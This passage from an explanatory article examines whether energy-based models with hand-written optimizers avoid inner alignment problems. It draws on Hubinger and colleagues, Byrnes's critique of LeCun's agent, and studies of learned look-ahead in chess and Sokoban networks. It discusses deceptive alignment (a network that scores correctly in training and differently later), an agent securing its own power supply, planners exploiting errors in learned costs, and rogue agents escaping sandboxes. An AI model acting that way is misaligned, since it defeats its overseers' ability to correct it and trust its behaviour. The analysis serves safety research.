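| System B, normal search | 38 | 27 | 35 |
| System B, ten times the starts | 30 | 22 | 48 |

System A behaves as if green were its goal. It still solves mazes, but for the wrong square, and more search makes it better at reaching that square. System B looks like a poor heuristic because it favors neither square strongly, and more search finds more broken paths whose energy is too low.

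The feedforward reading doesn't rule out the first row. An ordinary network trained on the same mazes could also learn to draw paths to green squares. To find out whether the energy contains the wrong target, the designers would have to compute E for the best path to each square and then try other optimizers. If E is lower for the green path and several optimizers find that path, the energy favors green. If E favors neither path and the behavior disappears when the original descent loop is replaced, the target was in the computation as a whole.

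The designers would also need to test system A in control mazes with a cross on blue and no green square. If it still finds the cross, that would show that its energy can use the cross but ranks green above it. If it fails, its energy may not depend on crosses. Training a second system with the cross off the green square in half of the mazes would show whether this kind of network can learn the intended target.

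### How the tests fit together

The table shows what each reading predicts for each test. In the feedforward column, the predictions for a new optimizer and a new start don't apply to an energy that measures distance from a finished answer, because such an energy passes both tests.

| Test | Goal | Scoring heuristic | Feedforward computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the optimizer | Similar answers wherever both searches reach low energy | Mostly similar answers, but stronger searches find more bad ones with low energy | Unrelated answers, even at lower energy |
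| Change the start | Similarly low energies, and one answer if only one is right | The same, with occasional isolated errors | Good answers only from the usual start |
| Edit the energy | The whole answer readjusts | The whole answer readjusts, and errors add up | The answer breaks or becomes an average |
| Plot energy against quality | Bad answers with low energy share an aim | Bad answers with low energy have little in common | Energy tracks quality near the usual path, if anywhere |
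| Break a correlation | Competent pursuit of the wrong target, which grows with more search | Mixed and broken answers, which more search can make worse | Perhaps a competent wrong answer, but one that depends on the usual search |

The goal and heuristic readings can both be true, and the tests can distinguish them only where E's estimate is wrong. If E ranked every answer correctly, a system that pursued low energy would give the same results as one that used E to estimate quality. Breaking the correlation would not distinguish them, because both systems would go to the cross.

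The feedforward reading is compatible with the other two if it means only that a fixed number of descent steps can be written as layers, which is true of every system here. It conflicts with both if it also means that the energy is meaningless away from the usual path. That stronger claim can be true for some inputs and false for others. For example, an energy might guide any optimizer well on 9×9 mazes but work only with its original loop on larger ones.

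Several results would leave the matter open. If a new optimizer gives worse answers at a higher energy, it may only be a bad optimizer. Agreement between all starts would be inconclusive unless the energy also passed an editing test. A tidy plot made only from ordinary candidates would be inconclusive too. In the maze, a system that went to the cross and the green square equally often, with unbroken paths, might have learned to accept either, or its energy might be too flat to separate them. None of the five tests changes what a system's outputs do in the world, so even system A's results would not show whether it would choose a different path if the same path led somewhere else.

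## Does writing the optimizer by hand remove the inner alignment problem?

Writing the optimizer by hand determines how a system searches. If the function that scores candidates is still learned, it can differ from the objective people trained it on, so some form of the inner alignment problem remains. People disagree about how much easier the problem becomes.

### What a hand-written optimizer makes easier

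The most obvious gain from writing the optimizer by hand is access to the learned objective, which Mikulik described. Anyone can compute the energy of any output, including outputs the system would never produce. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post about the agent LeCun proposed in 2022, argues that explicit planning would make the agent much easier to inspect. Its operators could read each plan before the agent carried it out and reject any that passed through a catastrophic state.

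Commenters were less sure, and one wrote that the agent would still be a "big old pile of vectors" with a cost function, and that people might not understand what the cost meant. An operator can calculate that a plan has an energy of 3.1 without learning which feature of the plan produced that number. The post also warns that the division into parts may not last, because a world model trained together with the other parts could start to learn its own policies.

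Programmers can also train the objective directly, which would distinguish the two objectives in Hubinger and colleagues' button and lamp example. If programmers train E to predict the reward at each moment, the data include moments when someone has just pressed the button and the lamp is still dark. An energy that favors button presses gets those moments wrong, and training corrects it.

The third argument is that a built-in search leaves training with less reason to produce another one. Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model that helps to test this. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. The base optimizer has P bits to spend across N situations that each need a different policy. Finding a learned search worth x bits costs f(x), so each situation receives

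(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and N is 100. With no learned search, each situation gets 10 bits. If finding a learned search worth 8 bits uses 200 of the 1,000 bits, each situation gets 8 + 8 = 16. The paper doesn't include a hand-written search in this model, but adding one worth 20 bits raises the two totals to 30 and 36, so the learned search still adds 6. In this model, then, the built-in search reduces the benefit of a learned one only if extra optimization stops being useful at some point. For example, the learned search adds nothing if the task needs only 30 bits, but it still helps if the task needs 36. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that built-in search "might decrease the benefit", which seems about right.

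### Where the training data run out

Hubinger and colleagues also note that hard-coding the search doesn't guarantee robust alignment, because a learned model of the base objective is "underdetermined off-distribution".

Their maze with red doors shows why. Let door(y) be 1 if a path y ends at a door and 0 otherwise, let red(y) do the same for red things, and suppose training produces the energy

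E(y) = −a·door(y) − (1 − a)·red(y)

for some a between 0 and 1. In training every door is red and nothing else is, so door(y) always equals red(y), and every value of a gives the same energies. Direct training can't choose between them. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the path to the door has energy −a and the path to the chair has energy −(1 − a). The system goes to the chair whenever a is below one half, and a better search won't change that.

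The data do not determine a, so other features of training do, possibly including how much computation the network uses. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may favor proxies, which stand in for the base objective and take less computation. They draw an analogy to humans, who evolved to desire food and dislike pain rather than to calculate how each meal would affect their number of descendants. A search with 10 starting points and 100 steps evaluates the energy about 1,000 times for each answer, so designers want a small, fast network. By Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, tight limits on computation make a hidden search less likely and a proxy more likely.

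### Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's agent

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the same limit applies twice to LeCun's agent, which has a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic that predicts that cost. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent couldn't drift toward bad behavior. He suggested that this cost might make the agent feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans.

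Nobody knows how to write a formula for joy in terms of pixels, so Byrnes guesses how an engineer might make the intrinsic cost respond to joy. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether a human is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The engineer then freezes the network and installs it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had something else in mind, but any version that responds to joy needs some way to recognize it.

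The agent now depends on two learned scores. The frozen network has to generalize from the rated frames to whatever the robot sees later, and the critic from costs the agent has already experienced to plans it has never tried. The search makes both problems harder because the planner looks for plans with low predicted costs, so a plan whose cost either network badly underestimates will look excellent. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that certain odd textures score far higher than any real person could.

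Ordinary testing may miss rare errors in a learned energy function. Suppose a network scores one plan in 10,000 as far better than it is. A test on 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan. A planner that compares a million plans will evaluate about 100 of these misjudged plans, and it will choose one if the error is large enough. Freezing the network prevents drift, but it also prevents the agent's experience from correcting the scores.

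Byrnes also objects to costs that work exactly as their designers intended. An agent that dislikes running out of power, and predicts that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own supply. This is an outer alignment problem, because the designers chose an objective with bad consequences and no learned score was wrong.

The criticism rests on reasoning and hypothetical examples, and its force depends on how capable the agent is. Still, Amos and Yarats's planner found "holes" in its learned reward on simple simulated robots, so the basic mechanism doesn't require great intelligence. Byrnes thinks the architecture could lead to controllable AI if somebody worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost, which he regards as a hard and unsolved technical problem.

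### What LeCun and the companies claim

LeCun presents safety as an advantage of this design. LeCun (2024) listed among his aims systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In his lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) described the systems of AMI Labs, the company he started after leaving Meta, as "controllable and safe". Such a system predicts the results of possible actions, searches for actions that accomplish its task, and obeys safety constraints that LeCun calls guardrail objectives. He contrasts this with agents built on language models, which in his view cannot predict the effects of their actions. He said that acting without this ability "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

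LeCun's most recent statements are more dismissive of the risk. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that view on October 1. A day later, *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he attributed recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. That may explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question of what an agent will aim for, whether or not it is contained.

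LeCun's diagrams show guardrails as costs that the planner computes at each predicted step, alongside the task cost. How much protection they give depends on how the planner combines them with the task cost. Suppose a slow plan has a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 0, while a fast, risky plan has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5. If the planner adds the costs, it chooses the risky plan, which totals 7 rather than 10. If it treats the guardrail as an absolute limit, it chooses the slow plan.

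In either case the guardrail applies to a predicted state. A rule that a robot must move slowly near people is easy to write and has no inner alignment problem itself, but something has to detect people in the predicted state. LeCun wants world models to predict abstract representations instead of pixels, so the detector will probably be another learned network, and the search can exploit its errors too.

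LeCun expects errors. In the same slides, he advises researchers to use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, and then to adjust the world model or the critic. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes that do little harm the first time. AMI Labs says in a statement reposted by Conffab that its agents will plan "subject to safety guardrails", and it names healthcare and industrial process control among the intended uses. In those fields, the first mistake can do serious harm.

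Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops energy-based reasoning systems, makes stronger claims. LeCun became the founding chair of its technical research board in January 2026 (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*), the same month the company announced pilot programs for its model Kona 1.0 with partners in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. Its product page, *Kona 1.0*, promises "Certainty, Not Probability" and says that the model "replaces trust with proof". An earlier company announcement, carried by SpaceDaily, said that language models "introduce safety risks" in settings such as national infrastructure, whereas energy-based models search for correct solutions.

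When a learned network computes the energy, low energy does not prove that an answer satisfies the constraints, because the network can assign low energy to an answer that breaks one. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* describes low energy as "more consistent with constraints / objectives" and high energy as a sign that something is broken. In the company's public demonstration, Kona solves Sudokus, where a few lines of code can check every answer with certainty. That certainty comes from the checking code, which would work equally well on a language model's answers. Without such a check, a guarantee requires a limit on how wrong the total energy can be, as in the condition that Roketlishvili and colleagues proved. Even a proof covers only the constraints somebody wrote down, and the constraints for a power grid are much harder to write than those for a Sudoku.

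### Can a second optimizer form inside the energy network?

All of this assumes that the energy network only computes a score. If the network itself runs a search, part of the overall search is no longer hand-written.

Two commenters discussed whether the networks in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, might contain a search of their own. One doubted it, because the program already had a hand-written search and nothing in training favored adding another. The other replied that an internal search would become more likely if the value network was trained to predict the results of games played with tree search. The first commenter conceded the point.

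A network that has to predict where a strong search will end up can do better if it looks ahead itself, which weakens the argument that built-in search removes the pressure for more search. In the discussion of LeCun's agent, someone asked where the pressure for a second optimizer would come from in a system that is already an optimizer. The reply was that each module has its own job, and optimizing may help it do that job. Another commenter was moderately optimistic that a value function could remain just a value function if its structure and training were narrowly suited to that purpose.

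Whether an energy network would benefit from doing its own search depends largely on whether judging an answer is as hard as finding one. A network can score a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but it would benefit from trying out completions if it had to score a half-filled grid by whether the grid can be completed. Logical Intelligence says its energies for partial reasoning traces can show which step introduced a contradiction. Detecting an existing contradiction may not require search, but predicting a dead end several steps away might.

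The best evidence that trained networks can look ahead comes from games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with tree search. They examined the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that represents each of the 64 squares separately. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500 that probably required some calculation.

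They looked for signs that the network represented the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply. In one test, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal values for a single square from the altered board's run into the puzzle's run. When they did this in a late-middle layer for the square where the second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In another test, a simple probe (a small model trained to read information from the network's internal values) predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

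Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they studied one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network does consider alternatives and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead. The network was trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training examples came from a hand-written search and rewarded looking ahead. This is close to what the second commenter predicted for AlphaGo.

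A network can also learn to plan when nobody has written a search into it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a small recurrent network that had learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found 59 channels (grids with one internal value per square of the board) that stored the routes the boxes and the player would take. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it prunes those that run into walls. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

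The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in these channels don't become weaker for longer routes. The network takes whichever route connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shorter route, though the researchers managed to make the network take the longer one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they call the network a "concrete example" of one, but credit it with only "sort of a value function". Their claim is reasonable but open to dispute, because the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and here the same internal values serve as both the plan and its score.

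None of these experiments examined an energy network. Jenner and colleagues measured effects on Leela's choice of move. Leela's value estimate comes from the same layers, but they didn't test whether that estimate uses the look-ahead. The Sokoban network has no outer search, so it can't show whether an outer search would have discouraged an inner one. A direct test would give an energy network half of a plan, probe it for the other half, and then disrupt that information to see whether the energy changes.

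Even if such a search existed, it might have little influence on what the system does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the same chess network had the right move in an intermediate layer and then replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead worked normally in those puzzles, but later layers favored safe play and overrode it. Pushing the network's internal values away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. An energy network could likewise contain a search whose results barely affect E. If the results do affect E, they influence what the system does, because the descent loop follows whatever ranking E gives.

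### One error under several names

Sandmann and colleagues also show how to classify an error. To find out whether the chess network had failed or its training objective was wrong for those puzzles, they ran the original training search on them. The puzzles had most likely never come up in training, but if they had, the search would have put an average of 93.1% of the training target on the correct move, so the fault was in the network.

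The same check works for an energy minimizer. Suppose a delivery robot chooses plans by minimizing an energy that predicts customers' ratings, and all its training deliveries took place on dry days. On a rainy day, it leaves a cardboard box on an open doorstep instead of ringing the bell. The doorstep plan has an energy of 1 and the bell plan has an energy of 3, so the search correctly chose the plan with the lower energy.

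The designers should first find out how customers would have rated the two plans. If customers were asked to rate only speed, they might have given the doorstep plan a 9 and the bell plan a 7. In that case the training objective was wrong, and the error is outer misalignment whether or not the learned energy function counts as an inner objective. Collecting more ratings from rainy days with the same form would only reinforce the error, so the designers have to change the form.

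If customers would have given the doorstep plan a 2 and the bell plan an 8, the name of the error depends on the reading:

| Reading of the energy | Name of the error | What to do beyond retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, with the ratings as the base objective | Inner misalignment | Find out what E favors, since the same aim may cause trouble in other conditions |
| A goal, with E as the specification given to the planner | Outer misalignment | The same |
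| A scoring heuristic | Generalization failure: a bad estimate of the rating | Search less hard, or check the chosen plan another way |
| A feedforward computation | Generalization failure: a wrong output for an unfamiliar input | Keep the descent schedule used in training |

The second row is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues, who say that programmers can set a base objective by training a model for it, as they do with reward models. Two people can agree about every fact and still describe the failure differently. Someone who regards the finished energy function as an instruction to a hand-written planner can say that the planner followed a bad instruction perfectly, while someone who regards the ratings as the instruction will say that training produced the wrong objective.

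They should also agree that the first remedy is to collect ratings for deliveries in the rain, include plans that a strong search finds, and retrain E. But the name given to the error affects what the designers do next. They may stop once rainy days go well if they think of it as a bad estimate, whereas if they suspect a wrong objective, they'll also test snow, heat and fragile parcels to see whether E favors speed over everything else.

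If the bell plan had the lower energy but the robot still chose the doorstep, the search would have failed to find the better plan. Running the search for more steps or from more starting points might fix that without retraining.

Retraining might not be enough if the energy network contained a capable search with an aim of its own. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer learns to behave as if it were aligned because doing so serves its own objective. Such a network might give rainy deliveries the right energies in training and different ones later, so good results on new examples would be weak evidence that the problem was gone, and researchers would have to look inside the network. Nothing reported about the chess or Sokoban networks suggests that they represent their own training, and there is little reason to expect a bare energy network that scores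 parcel routes to do so.
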